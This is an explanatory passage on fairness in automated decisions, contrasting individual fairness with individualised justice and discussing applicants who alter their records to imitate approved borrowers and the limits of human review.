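A proof for every input covers every possible record, but a record doesn't describe everything about a person. Binns contrasts individual fairness with what the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls individualised justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own circumstances rather than generalising from similar ones. A classifier gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, so by this standard it still judges people as members of a group, though a much smaller one.

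People can also change their records in response to the classifier. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants who imitate a similar person who was accepted, for instance by adjusting their finances to resemble an approved borrower's. A proof for every input also covers the altered record, so it guarantees that the imitator is treated much like the person they copied.

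A human reviewer could check things the record leaves out, such as why an applicant missed a payment or whether a reported income is genuine. But two applicants with identical records might then get different decisions, which individual fairness forbids if its similarity metric uses only the record.
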